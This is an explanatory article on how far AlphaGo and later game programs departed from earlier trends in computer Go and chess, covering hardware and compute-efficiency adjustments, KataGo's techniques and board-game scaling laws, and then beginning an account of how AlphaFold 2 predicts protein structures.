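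Handicaps in games against professionals are a separate check, and they show the same disagreement. The handicap programs needed fell from seven stones in 2010 to four in 2012. At that rate they would have needed none by about the end of 2014, so AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 came slightly late. But over the next four years the handicap fell by only one stone. At that slower rate the last three stones would have taken until 2028, which makes AlphaGo twelve years early. These were single games against different people, and Takemiya, Ishida and Kobayashi were former champions in their sixties, so they were probably easier opponents than Lee Sedol.

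AlphaGo's jump was smaller than those made by nuclear weapons or the telegraph, whichever ordinary estimate of the earlier rate of progress is used. It felt more dramatic partly because beating a professional in an even game is a threshold, like crossing the Atlantic without stopping. From 2011 to 2015, Go programs had played at the level of the strongest amateurs without making headlines. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, which she dates to 2017.

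But AlphaGo also kept improving much faster than earlier Go programs had. In October 2017, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185, about 2,000 points above the version that played Fan Hui two years earlier. That is a gain of roughly 1,000 points a year, more than four times the long-run rate. If those two years are treated as one jump, AlphaGo Zero's 3,256-point lead over Crazy Stone equals 14 years of progress even at 230 points a year, the faster of the two past rates. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 12 years.

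Other programs followed quickly once DeepMind published its methods. In November 2016, a new version of Zen, rebuilt around deep learning, played three even games against the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun and won one. By March 2017, Zen and Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, were sometimes beating professionals.

### What people had predicted

AlphaGo's reputation for arriving a decade early comes in large part from a 2014 prediction by Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone and invented Monte Carlo tree search. A journalist asked him when a program would win without a handicap. He replied, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he didn't like making predictions.

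Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed the feat was at least a decade away, and cited three sources. One is the 2014 magazine article with Coulom's guess. The other two are from 2000 and 2002, more than a decade before the Fan Hui match.

Many experts were nevertheless surprised. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions on the day of the announcement. Francesca Rossi of IBM said AI researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but had not expected it so soon, and Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute said many experts had thought it would take more than ten years. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was impressed but pointed out that the world's best players were considerably stronger than Fan Hui.

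Some people had expected a much earlier date. Michael Bowling, who had led the team that essentially solved a form of two-player poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. At a meeting of game AI specialists around the same time, the general view was that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

The best forecast of when Go programs would overtake the best humans came from Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya. In 2011 he extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that it would take about four years, which was wrong by about a year. He was somewhat lucky, because the trend slowed soon afterwards, and the same method would probably have given a later date in 2014. Still, his forecast suggests that AlphaGo was much less surprising given the long-run data than it was to people relying on their impressions of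 the field.

### Adjusting for hardware, people and data

AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in early 2016 that even these comparisons made AlphaGo look more sudden than it was. DeepMind had put far more resources into Go than anyone before it, and AI researchers had not been tracking how much progress to expect from such an effort. A fair trend would account for the difference in resources.

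He began with hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, more than any Go program on record had used. He thought that comparing it with Crazy Stone meant comparing two different states of the art, one for a small team with a small computer and the other for some of the world's best AI researchers with a huge one. He would have liked to see Crazy Stone or Zen19X run on a similar cluster.

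Team size also mattered. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, as many as on a large project like Deep Blue, while Grace's list of earlier Go programs consists almost entirely of work by individuals, pairs and university groups. Several of DeepMind's researchers, including David Silver and Aja Huang, were also experts in computer Go, and some of their knowledge went into the program's hand-designed features. Brundage said he would have been more impressed if DeepMind had taken its existing program for Atari video games and simply applied it to Go.

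His remaining adjustment was for data. AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games, and in early 2016 nobody could tell how much of its strength came from them.

Brundage thought that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early on the raw numbers, and that it wasn't obvious whether it was early at all on a properly adjusted trend. His evidence on hardware came mostly from DeepMind's own test of AlphaGo on different machines, at two seconds per move:

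| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The same program goes from strong amateur to professional level when it runs on more hardware. Brundage concluded from this that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later, with the same algorithm but much better computers, Go programs might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. Ten or twenty years earlier, the algorithm would probably have been far below professional level, so on this view the size of a jump depends partly on when someone attempts it.

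The table also shows that most of the cluster added little. More than half of the 987-point range comes from adding a second GPU, presumably because one GPU could not run both neural networks fast enough. The cluster that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many GPUs and 25 times as many CPUs as the single machine, and was 250 points stronger. AlphaGo on one machine would still have been far ahead of every other program.

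Even the version of AlphaGo with one GPU was rated 252 points above Crazy Stone, although it had less time per move. It had 48 CPUs to Crazy Stone's 32, and the two ratings come from different tests, but this is about as close to equal hardware as DeepMind's data allow. At one dan a year, 252 points is roughly one year of progress.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on the same machine without its neural networks. Using only playouts and a simpler way of choosing which moves to search, it was rated 1,457, compared with 2,890 for the full program. The networks added over 1,400 points on that machine. This gain overstates AlphaGo's advance over other programs, because the stripped-down version was much weaker than Crazy Stone and did not use the machine's eight GPUs.

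Grace's estimates of how much hardware helped older programs allow a rough adjustment for AlphaGo's greater computing power. Doubling a Go program's computing power added about 100 Elo points, and less as the program got stronger. If one GPU counts as fifty CPUs, which is a guess, the single-machine version of AlphaGo had 14 times Crazy Stone's computing power. Those 3.8 doublings would add at most 380 points, leaving about 580 of the 961 unexplained. Grace thought that hardware also accounted for around half of past progress in Go, so better algorithms had been adding perhaps 115 points a year. At that rate, 580 points is about five years of progress. The same calculation for the full cluster leaves about 380 points, or a little over three years.

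At the slower pace of 2011 to 2015, those results become about 20 and 13 years. Hardware explains much of AlphaGo's lead, but the estimate depends more on the choice of past rate than on the hardware adjustment.

The other adjustments have not held up equally well. Human game records turned out to be unnecessary, since AlphaGo Zero became much stronger than AlphaGo in 2017 without them. The records had also given AlphaGo little advantage over its rivals, because Crazy Stone and Zen had learned from human games too.

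The size of the team is harder to dismiss, and it probably explains much of the jump. But the jump was just as large for someone watching the rankings. Google's computers and DeepMind's researchers existed before 2014, and nobody else had used resources like these on Go, which had little commercial value. A trend adjusted for effort would have helped only a forecaster who also knew that a company was about to make that effort. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky making a related point, that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and broke the trend anyway.

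AI Impacts identified hardware-adjusted Go as a case worth investigating but seems never to have completed the study, and Go is not among the finished case studies in AI Impacts (2015). The closest later work is a thesis by Araujo (2021), which estimates that computing power explains between 38% and 94% of the improvement in computer chess and Go. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to other fields. An average share like this supports Brundage's general point about hardware, but it can't settle whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend, because even a trend that is 90% due to hardware could contain one large algorithmic jump. No published study seems to have calculated the size of AlphaGo's discontinuity relative to a hardware-adjusted trend.

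### The much smaller jump in chess

Chess has far better records than Go. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has tested programs against one another on standard computers since the 1980s. The top rating rose by about 50 Elo points a year, and Grace thought hardware accounted for roughly half of this. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

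The largest irregularity was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. SSDF had just moved to new computers with four times as many processor cores, each twice as fast, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. A new program, Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists showed a jump at about that date without a change of hardware, so the jump was partly due to Rybka.

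These ratings don't include AlphaZero, so they can't show whether it broke the trend. DeepMind never released the program, and it ran on chips that SSDF did not have. Deep Blue is missing for similar reasons. The evidence on AlphaZero has to come from DeepMind's own matches against Stockfish.

In the first match, which Silver and colleagues reported in December 2017, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points, or two years of progress at the usual rate. This version of Stockfish had won the 2016 computer championship, so about one year of progress would have been expected by the time of the match, leaving a discontinuity of about one year.

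Many chess players thought the match was unfair. One reader of CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post on a Princeton blog, complained that Stockfish had to play without its tables of openings and endgames. Both programs also had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves for difficult ones, as it normally would. The reader put AlphaZero's true rating at about 2,780, no better than a top human player. Ed Felten, the computer scientist who wrote the post, doubted it was anywhere near that low.

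Stockfish was also short of memory. It had one gigabyte for storing positions it had already analysed and examined 70 million positions a second, so the space would presumably have filled within seconds.

DeepMind addressed most of these complaints in a 1,000-game match that it published a year later. Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory, endgame tables and three hours for each game, plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero's lead fell from 100 Elo points to 52. AlphaZero also won shorter matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, so it was clearly the better player. But 52 points is about one year of progress, and the Stockfish version in the main match was already about a year old. AlphaZero's rating was therefore close to what the trend predicted for the best chess program at the time.

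The Elo scale may hide some of the improvement. Felten argued that chess ratings have a ceiling, since no program can do better than perfect play. Suppose a program makes a mistake on one move in a hundred and a game lasts fifty moves. It plays about half its games without a mistake and should score at least half the points in those, so it would score 25% or more against a perfect opponent. That puts it no more than about 200 points below perfection. Using Ken Regan's research on how often programs make mistakes, Felten put the ceiling at around 3,600, with Stockfish at about 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. On those figures, AlphaZero covered half of the remaining distance to perfect play in one step. The ceiling is only an estimate, though, and one experienced correspondence player replied that AlphaZero's new style of play was a reason to think chess programs had been further from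 perfect than people believed.

AlphaZero's first match in shogi suggests that the size of the lead depended heavily on the strength of the existing programs. Using the same algorithm as in chess, AlphaZero scored 91% against the shogi program Elmo, a lead of about 400 Elo points, compared with 100 in chess. By then, chess programs had been better than any human for twenty years, while shogi programs had only recently beaten human champions. In Go, where no program had been close to the best professionals, AlphaGo led earlier programs by over 1,200 points.

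In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, using a design that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi programs two years earlier. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program can update most of the network's first layer from the previous position instead of recalculating it. This makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. Stockfish kept its alpha-beta search, showing that neural networks could work well in chess without the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaZero used. The first network learned from positions that Stockfish had scored with its handwritten formula. Later ones also learned from games by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's published method. The developers removed the handwritten formula in 2023.

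## How much less computing power did later Go programs need, and why?

AlphaGo ran on 176 GPUs when it beat Fan Hui in October 2015. Two years later, AlphaGo Zero was about 2,000 Elo points stronger and ran on four TPUs. The computation needed for training fell later. KataGo, an open-source program from 2019, surpassed Facebook's ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the training computation.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Hardware in play | Training compute |
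|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | about 3 GPU-years for the first policy network; no total available |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | several months; no total available |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | no total available |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | about 4.4 times AlphaZero's |
| AlphaZero | December 2017 | not comparable | 4 TPUs | about 41 TPU-years |
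| ELF OpenGo | 2019 | not comparable | 1 GPU in tests | about 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | 2019 | 69 to 96 above ELF OpenGo | 1 GPU in tests | about 1.4 GPU-years |

The ratings of the four AlphaGo versions are comparable because Silver and colleagues ran them in a single tournament at five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero has never played KataGo, so no single rating scale covers both the top and the bottom of the table.

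The compute figures count time on different chips. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year, but KataGo trained on V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 and which were much faster than AlphaGo Fan's GPUs. A TPU-year is a year on another type of chip. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) estimates that AlphaZero used 41 TPU-years, which is three days on 5,000 TPUs. DeepMind's preprint gave 34 hours for the Go run, which would be 19 TPU-years with the same 5,000 TPUs, and VentureBeat later reported 13 days, which would be 178.

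The hardware AlphaGo needed to play fell in two steps. In a chart from Silver and Hassabis, AlphaGo Fan's power rating is over 40,000 watts and AlphaGo Lee's is about 10,000. AlphaGo Lee's networks were larger, so that drop came from switching to TPUs. The second step, from 48 TPUs to four, came with a gain of over 1,100 Elo points, and DeepMind credited it mainly to better algorithms.

Training compute probably went up even as the compute needed to play fell. The games that trained AlphaGo Fan's value network took little compute to generate, because the policy network played them without any search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move of its 29 million training games. Doing without human games made training require much more compute.

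### Which changes made AlphaGo Zero stronger?

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind compared four neural network designs by training each on the same fixed set of games, which AlphaGo Zero had played against itself after 72 hours of training. Two designs used AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers and two used AlphaGo Zero's residual blocks. Within each pair, one design had separate policy and value networks and the other combined them into one. All four played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move.

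Residual blocks added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, although the merged network was slightly worse at predicting moves. Part of this gain came from speed, because a program that evaluates one network instead of two can examine more positions in five seconds. Silver and colleagues thought the more important reason was that a network trained on both tasks has to learn features useful for both, which makes it less likely to memorise its training data.

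These gains add up to about 1,200 points, or five-sixths of AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point lead over AlphaGo Lee. This does not show that network design explains five-sixths of the improvement, because all four designs learned from AlphaGo Zero's games, which were far better than anything available to train AlphaGo Lee. The experiment measures the value of the design once good games exist, but does not address how to produce them. It could also understate the design's importance, since in real self-play a better network generates better games for its own next round of training. The residual networks were also deeper. AlphaGo Lee's network had 12 convolutional layers and AlphaGo Zero's 20 blocks contain about 40, so some of the first 600 points may come from size.

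The new design also helped with human data. After 72 hours of training on human games, DeepMind's comparison network predicted 60.4% of the human moves correctly, compared with 57.0% for the 2016 policy network. It still lost to the self-play version, perhaps partly because the human collection has only 160,000 game results. To stop the network from memorising them, DeepMind cut the weight on predicting the winner to a hundredth of its usual value.

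AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's method but started from human games. It was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, so more than three-quarters of the improvement from Lee to Zero came before DeepMind stopped using human knowledge of Go. Because the amount of training Master needed is unknown, the comparison can't show whether human games reduced the computation required.

### Did AlphaZero need eight times less compute?

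The best-known estimate of efficiency gains in Go comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper measures algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same performance, a factor known as the compute efficiency gain. According to OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level a year later with 8 times less compute. For image recognition, the gain was 44 times between 2012 and 2019.

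The calculation has two parts. An earlier estimate put AlphaZero's total training compute at 4.4 times less than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero also caught up with AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so:

compute efficiency gain = 4.4 × (700,000 ÷ 390,000) ≈ 8

The eightfold saving may come from combining the computation used by one version of AlphaGo Zero with the playing strength of another. The computation needed for self-play is roughly proportional to the number of games, the simulations per move and the depth of the network. AlphaZero played 21 million games at 800 simulations with 20 blocks. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero run had 29 million games at 1,600 simulations with 40 blocks, or 5.5 times as much computation, which is fairly close to the 4.4. But DeepMind tested AlphaZero against the three-day AlphaGo Zero, which needed only 4.9 million games at 1,600 simulations with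 20 blocks. AlphaZero's full run used about twice as much computation as that. If AlphaZero matched the three-day version at 390,000 steps, it needed about 20% more computation than that version, and there was no eightfold saving.

Hernandez and Brown kept the Go figure separate from their main results because it covers one research group over a short period. They also lacked the data to compare either program with AlphaGo Lee. The evidence for a large efficiency gain is much better for the Go programs that came after AlphaZero.

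### KataGo

DeepMind published its methods but not its programs, so other groups had to rebuild them. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, and the program won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes another replication, Leela Zero, which trained for years on GPU time donated by volunteers.

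Wu trained KataGo at Jane Street, a trading firm, on about 27 V100s for 19 days. Like AlphaGo Zero, it started from random play, and it played 4.2 million games against itself. In three 400-game matches on a single GPU, it won 60% to 64% of the points against the finished ELF OpenGo. KataGo used 1.4 GPU-years and ELF OpenGo used 74, about 53 times as many. Wu also found a factor of about 50 by comparing how often each program evaluated its network during self-play, adjusted for network size, which removes most of the difference in hardware.

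The main new techniques deal with weaknesses in AlphaZero's training.

KataGo used **playout cap randomization**, which varies the length of the search between moves, to play more games with the same computing power. The value network gets only one result to learn from per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy network needs longer searches, because a short search mostly repeats the network's first guess. AlphaZero used 800 simulations for every move as a compromise. KataGo initially ran a full search of 600 on a random quarter of moves and a fast search of 100 on the rest, and trained only on the positions with a full search. With 1,800 simulations, a program that always uses 600 per move can play three moves, all usable for training. KataGo can play eight on average, two of them usable, so it finishes games nearly three times as fast and loses only a third of its policy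 examples.

**Forced playouts and policy target pruning.** The random noise in AlphaZero's search brings in unusual moves, but a good one can look bad at first, and the search then drops it. KataGo guarantees each move it tries at the root a minimum number of visits:

minimum visits = √(2 × P × N)

P is the move's probability after adding noise, and N is the number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 2% gets about five visits out of 600. Most of these moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to copy the wasted visits. KataGo subtracts them before training unless the search found the move to be good. This lets the search explore widely without training the network to play bad moves.

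A convolutional layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information from one corner takes many layers to reach another. At a few places in its network, KataGo uses **global pooling**, which computes the average and maximum of some features over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. This matters in Go because of a situation called ko, in which the right local move depends on what threats each player has elsewhere.

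KataGo's network also predicts the opponent's next move, who will own each point at the end of the game, and the final score. These auxiliary targets improve training, although the search doesn't need them to choose a move. If a player loses because one corner dies, KataGo's network learns which corner caused the loss, whereas AlphaZero's learns only that the position was lost.

Wu also gave the network some Go-specific inputs that AlphaGo Zero had done without, such as whether a ladder works. To measure how much each technique helped, he ran ablations, experiments that each remove one component and train the rest for about two days. The factor in the table is how many times longer the reduced version took to reach its rating than the full version took to reach the same rating.

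| Removed component | Elo after about two days | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and target pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Opponent's next move as a target | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |

Multiplied together, the six factors come to 9.1. The four techniques that Wu considers general contribute a factor of 3.6, and the two that depend on the rules of Go contribute 2.6.

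The measured factor of 50 is about 5.5 times the 9.1 from the ablations. Wu thinks the 9.1 is too low, because the ablation runs were short. Three of the techniques (global pooling, target pruning and predicting the opponent's move) made little difference early on and were still becoming more useful when the runs stopped. He attributes some of the remaining gap to differences in infrastructure and implementation. He couldn't check this, since it would have meant rebuilding a system with thousands of chips.

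KataGo also differed from ELF OpenGo in ways that the ablations did not test. ELF OpenGo used 1,600 simulations per move, while KataGo averaged 225 at first and 400 later. KataGo began with a small network and moved to the full 20-block size only after a week. By Wu's formula, its first network needed 1/24 as much computation per evaluation as its last. These two choices could explain much of the missing factor. Multiplying the six numbers gives only an approximate total, because techniques with overlapping benefits would each look less valuable when removed alone.

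KataGo was only about 10 times more efficient than Leela Zero. Wu considers this figure conservative, because Leela Zero had a larger final network and also learned from some of ELF OpenGo's games, and he did not count the computing power used to generate those games. Still, it suggests that part of the 50-fold gain over ELF OpenGo arose because Facebook's training run used an unusual amount of computing power.

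### Does this carry over to other games?

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess program trained from random play for two and a half days on a single machine with eight GPUs. The program reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale calibrated with Stockfish 13. Its training took 20 GPU-days, compared with about 1,900 TPU-days for AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run, but the two results differ greatly in strength as well as hardware. The strongest opponent Braun used was a version of Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move, while the version AlphaZero beat examined 70 million per second.

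Several of KataGo's ideas worked in chess, including global pooling, pruned targets and starting with a smaller network, but mixing fast and full searches did not. Chess games are shorter and their results are easier to learn from, so finishing more games helped less. The fast searches took 43% of the search effort and produced no policy examples. They also left the GPUs partly idle, because too few full searches remained to fill a batch.

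Other savings looked good until Braun measured the whole system. One method searched difficult positions more and matched a deep search's choices more closely, but the resulting programs were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Another skipped 14% of the search but shortened the training cycle by only 3%, because most of the search ran while the program was waiting for something else. Braun credits the final rating to the whole system rather than to any single technique, and such efficiency gains are hard to predict from the parts, even for the person who built them.

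### More computing power still helped

After the original run of 1.4 GPU-years, KataGo's developers did a larger one that used 6,730 V100 GPU-days, and volunteers then continued the training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated the total so they could judge how little computing power an attack on KataGo needed by comparison. Based on the amounts of training data, they estimated at least 15,881 GPU-days. This is 31 times the computing power of the original run, but still less than the roughly 27,000 GPU-days used for ELF OpenGo.

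KataGo became much stronger through the extra training and improvements to its methods. Two comparisons by Wang and colleagues, taken together, imply that the later network with 512 simulations per move was about 900 Elo points stronger than the original network was with 1,600. This figure is rough because rating differences may not add up across different sets of games.

Small games allow cleaner measurements because researchers can train hundreds of programs. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones applied AlphaZero's method to Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. A program with twice as much compute as its opponent won about two-thirds of its games.

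Compute used in training and compute used during play could substitute for each other. On the 9×9 board, ten times more training let Jones cut the search by a factor of about 15 at the same strength. This makes it less surprising that AlphaGo Zero played on so little hardware, since its training had already replaced much of the search it would otherwise have needed.

Jones also looked for sudden spikes in strength, which might have shown a network learning a key idea, but found none. Strength rose smoothly with compute, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. He cautioned that this might be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

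Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, another game of making lines. They express the result as a power law. If two programs had training compute C₁ and C₂, the first one's expected score is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + (C₂ ÷ C₁)^α)

Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 in both Connect Four and Pentago, and calculated about 1.3 for Jones's Hex results. A program with twice its opponent's compute would score 59% at the lower value and 71% at the higher one. A tenfold increase in compute is worth 220 Elo points in Connect Four and Pentago, compared with about 500 in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though their networks varied only in width while Jones's also varied in depth. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that developers can use a curve relating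 compute to playing strength to plan the compute for a given rating before training.

On these curves, KataGo's 50-fold efficiency gain corresponds to an increase of between 370 and 850 Elo points for the same computing power. Nobody has shown that either curve applies to full-size Go, so this is only a rough estimate.

Neumann and Gros also found that the best network size grows as roughly the 0.6 power of training compute. On their curve, the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used. The long flat ends of DeepMind's training curves fit this explanation. But it extrapolates a long way, from simple networks on small games to residual networks on Go, and smaller networks have the advantage of searching more positions in a timed game. If the explanation is even partly right, DeepMind could have achieved some of the later reduction in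 compute by balancing network size and length of training differently.

### New chess programs on old computers

Chess has a much longer record of how much computing power a program needs to run. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) estimated how slow a computer could be and still play as well as Garry Kasparov with modern software. He made Stockfish 8 search fewer and fewer positions, measured the loss in strength and matched each speed to an old machine. He found that Stockfish 8 could reach Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 on a 100 MHz 486, a home computer from 1994. IBM had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat him in 1997.

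At its largest, the gap between old and new software equalled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. Hippke treats this as a measure of compute overhang, meaning existing computing power that a more efficient method could use at once. The computers of 1994 were already good enough and lacked only the program. However, he kept memory constant, which makes very old machines look better than they were. Developers also tuned Stockfish with huge numbers of test games on fast computers, so nobody could easily have written it in 1994.

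Neural networks gained less from this kind of overhang. On a Pentium from the 1990s, Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to play at the same strength, and some networks would not fit on old machines. More efficient software can use an existing stock of computers only if those computers are suited to running it.

A year later Hippke reversed the test. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), he gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, more time until it matched Stockfish 13, from 2021, which took 32 times as much compute. If the improvement was steady, the compute needed for a given strength halved about every 19 months. A good home computer became only eight times faster in those years, which closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list. Better software closed the rest. He tested only fast games of 30 seconds or less, and the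 period includes Stockfish's switch to a neural network in 2020.

### The order of events

*Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) describes the design effort and computing resources behind the original AlphaGo as unprecedented. OpenAI suggests that new AI capabilities often require a lot of computing power at first, and much less after refinements.

Efficiency figures can understate the first advance, because nobody can measure a gain in compute efficiency until some program has reached the level in question. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest algorithmic gain often comes before that point. As an untested illustration, they guess that DQN, DeepMind's earlier method for playing Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to reach the same level in Go.

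A more cautious estimate, based on AlphaGo's ratings, is that Crazy Stone would have needed at least 50 times more running compute to close the 580-point Elo gap that remained after adjusting for hardware. This assumes that each doubling of computing power adds at most 100 Elo points. The gain is as large as KataGo's reduction in training compute, and it came in one step.

Later reductions in computing power came from smaller improvements. None of the techniques tested in KataGo reduced the computing power needed by more than a factor of 1.65, and some revived ideas from before AlphaGo, such as predicting the opponent's reply, which came from Facebook's Darkforest. When Wu tested these techniques, he could compare each change with programs that already played at a superhuman level. Before 2015 there was no superhuman program to make more efficient, so there was no efficiency trend from which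 anyone could have predicted AlphaGo.

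## How does AlphaFold 2 predict a protein's structure?

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's amino acid sequence, gathers related sequences from other organisms, and uses them to calculate the position of every atom except the hydrogens.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long. Each of the twenty standard kinds contributes the same short piece of backbone, a nitrogen atom and two carbons, plus a side chain that differs from kind to kind. Some side chains carry an electric charge, some avoid water, and some are bulky. These properties make most chains fold into a particular shape, in which parts coil into helices or line up side by side as sheets. Amino acids hundreds of places apart in the chain can end up touching.

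A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but measuring that shape takes months or years of laboratory work. DNA sequencing, by contrast, yields protein sequences in bulk. Jumper and colleagues report that around 100,000 different proteins have known structures, while billions have known sequences.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure from its sequence without simulating how the chain folds. A simulation would calculate the forces between atoms and move them in tiny steps. This needs too much computation even for moderate-sized proteins, and models of the forces aren't accurate enough. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had built an earlier neural network for predicting structures, calls the way a chain folds a completely different problem, which might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve.

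### How evolution reveals contacts

Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. A multiple sequence alignment is a table of these versions, lined up so that matching positions share a column. Here is an invented one for a very short protein, with a letter for each amino acid:

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | E | L | S | A | V | K | T |
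| B | G | E | I | S | A | V | K | T |
| C | G | K | L | S | G | V | E | T |
| D | G | K | L | T | A | I | E | T |
| E | G | E | L | T | A | V | K | S |
| F | G | K | I | S | A | V | E | S |

Positions 2 and 7 change together. Glutamate (E) is negatively charged and lysine (K) is positively charged. If the two positions changed independently, about half the species would have two like charges there, but none does. The likely reason is that the two side chains touch in the folded protein and their opposite charges hold it together. A mutation that reversed one charge would weaken the structure, so evolution would favour a second mutation that reversed the other. If so, the chain must bend back on itself between the two positions. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's 2021 blog post *AlphaFold 2 is here* uses the same kind of charge swap as an example and warns that real cases are rarely as clear-cut.

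Six sequences would be far too few in practice. Two positions can appear to change together by chance, or because several species inherited both letters from a common ancestor. Correlations can also be indirect. If position 2 touches position 7, and position 7 touches position 12, positions 2 and 12 may change together without touching.

From the 1990s, researchers tried to use this signal, but their methods looked at one pair of positions at a time and couldn't separate direct correlations from indirect ones. According to Lupas and colleagues, direct coupling analysis improved on this from around 2010 by fitting all the pairs at once. In 2017, neural networks began to predict contacts well even from alignments with few sequences.

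### What the first AlphaFold did

Programs before AlphaFold had two main ways of building a structure. If a related protein had a known structure, they used that structure as a template. This often works because shapes change more slowly than sequences. Myoglobins, the oxygen-storing proteins in muscle, can look almost the same in two animals even when only a quarter of their amino acids match.

When there was no template, the most successful programs used fragment assembly. They changed the shape of one short stretch of chain at a time and mostly kept changes that improved a score based on statistics from known structures. Each attempt took many thousands of changes, and the program had to make many attempts. Predicted contacts helped by adding a bonus to the score when amino acids predicted to be in contact came close together.

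DeepMind's first AlphaFold, from 2018, predicted distances instead of contacts. A contact prediction gives only the chance that two amino acids are within 8 ångströms of each other. AlphaFold's convolutional network divided the range from 2 to 22 ångströms into 64 intervals and gave a probability for each one, for every pair of amino acids. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, describe how they turned these probabilities into a score for any proposed structure:

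V = −Σ [log P(d) − log P₀(d)]

The sum runs over all pairs, and d is the distance between the pair in the proposed structure. P is the network's probability for that distance, and P₀ is the probability without any information about the sequence. A lower score is better. If P is 0.40 and P₀ is 0.05, the pair lowers the score by 2.1. If P is 0.01 instead, the pair raises the score by 1.6.

A separate program then searched for the structure with the lowest score. It started from a rough guess and repeatedly adjusted two angles per amino acid in whatever direction lowered the score. It repeated this search up to 5,000 times for each protein, from different starting points, and the best result became the prediction. DeepMind had relied on fragment assembly until it added this method partway through the 2018 CASP round.

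AlQuraishi points out that separating the two steps allows the predicted distances to contradict one another. Suppose the most likely distances are 5 ångströms from A to B, 5 from B to C and 15 from A to C. No three points in space fit those numbers, so the second step has to find a compromise. DeepMind also trained the network only to predict distances, so it never used errors in the finished structure to correct the network.

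### AlphaFold 2's inputs

For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind replaced the first version's whole design with an end-to-end network, which computes the atoms' coordinates from the alignment and learns from errors in the final structure.

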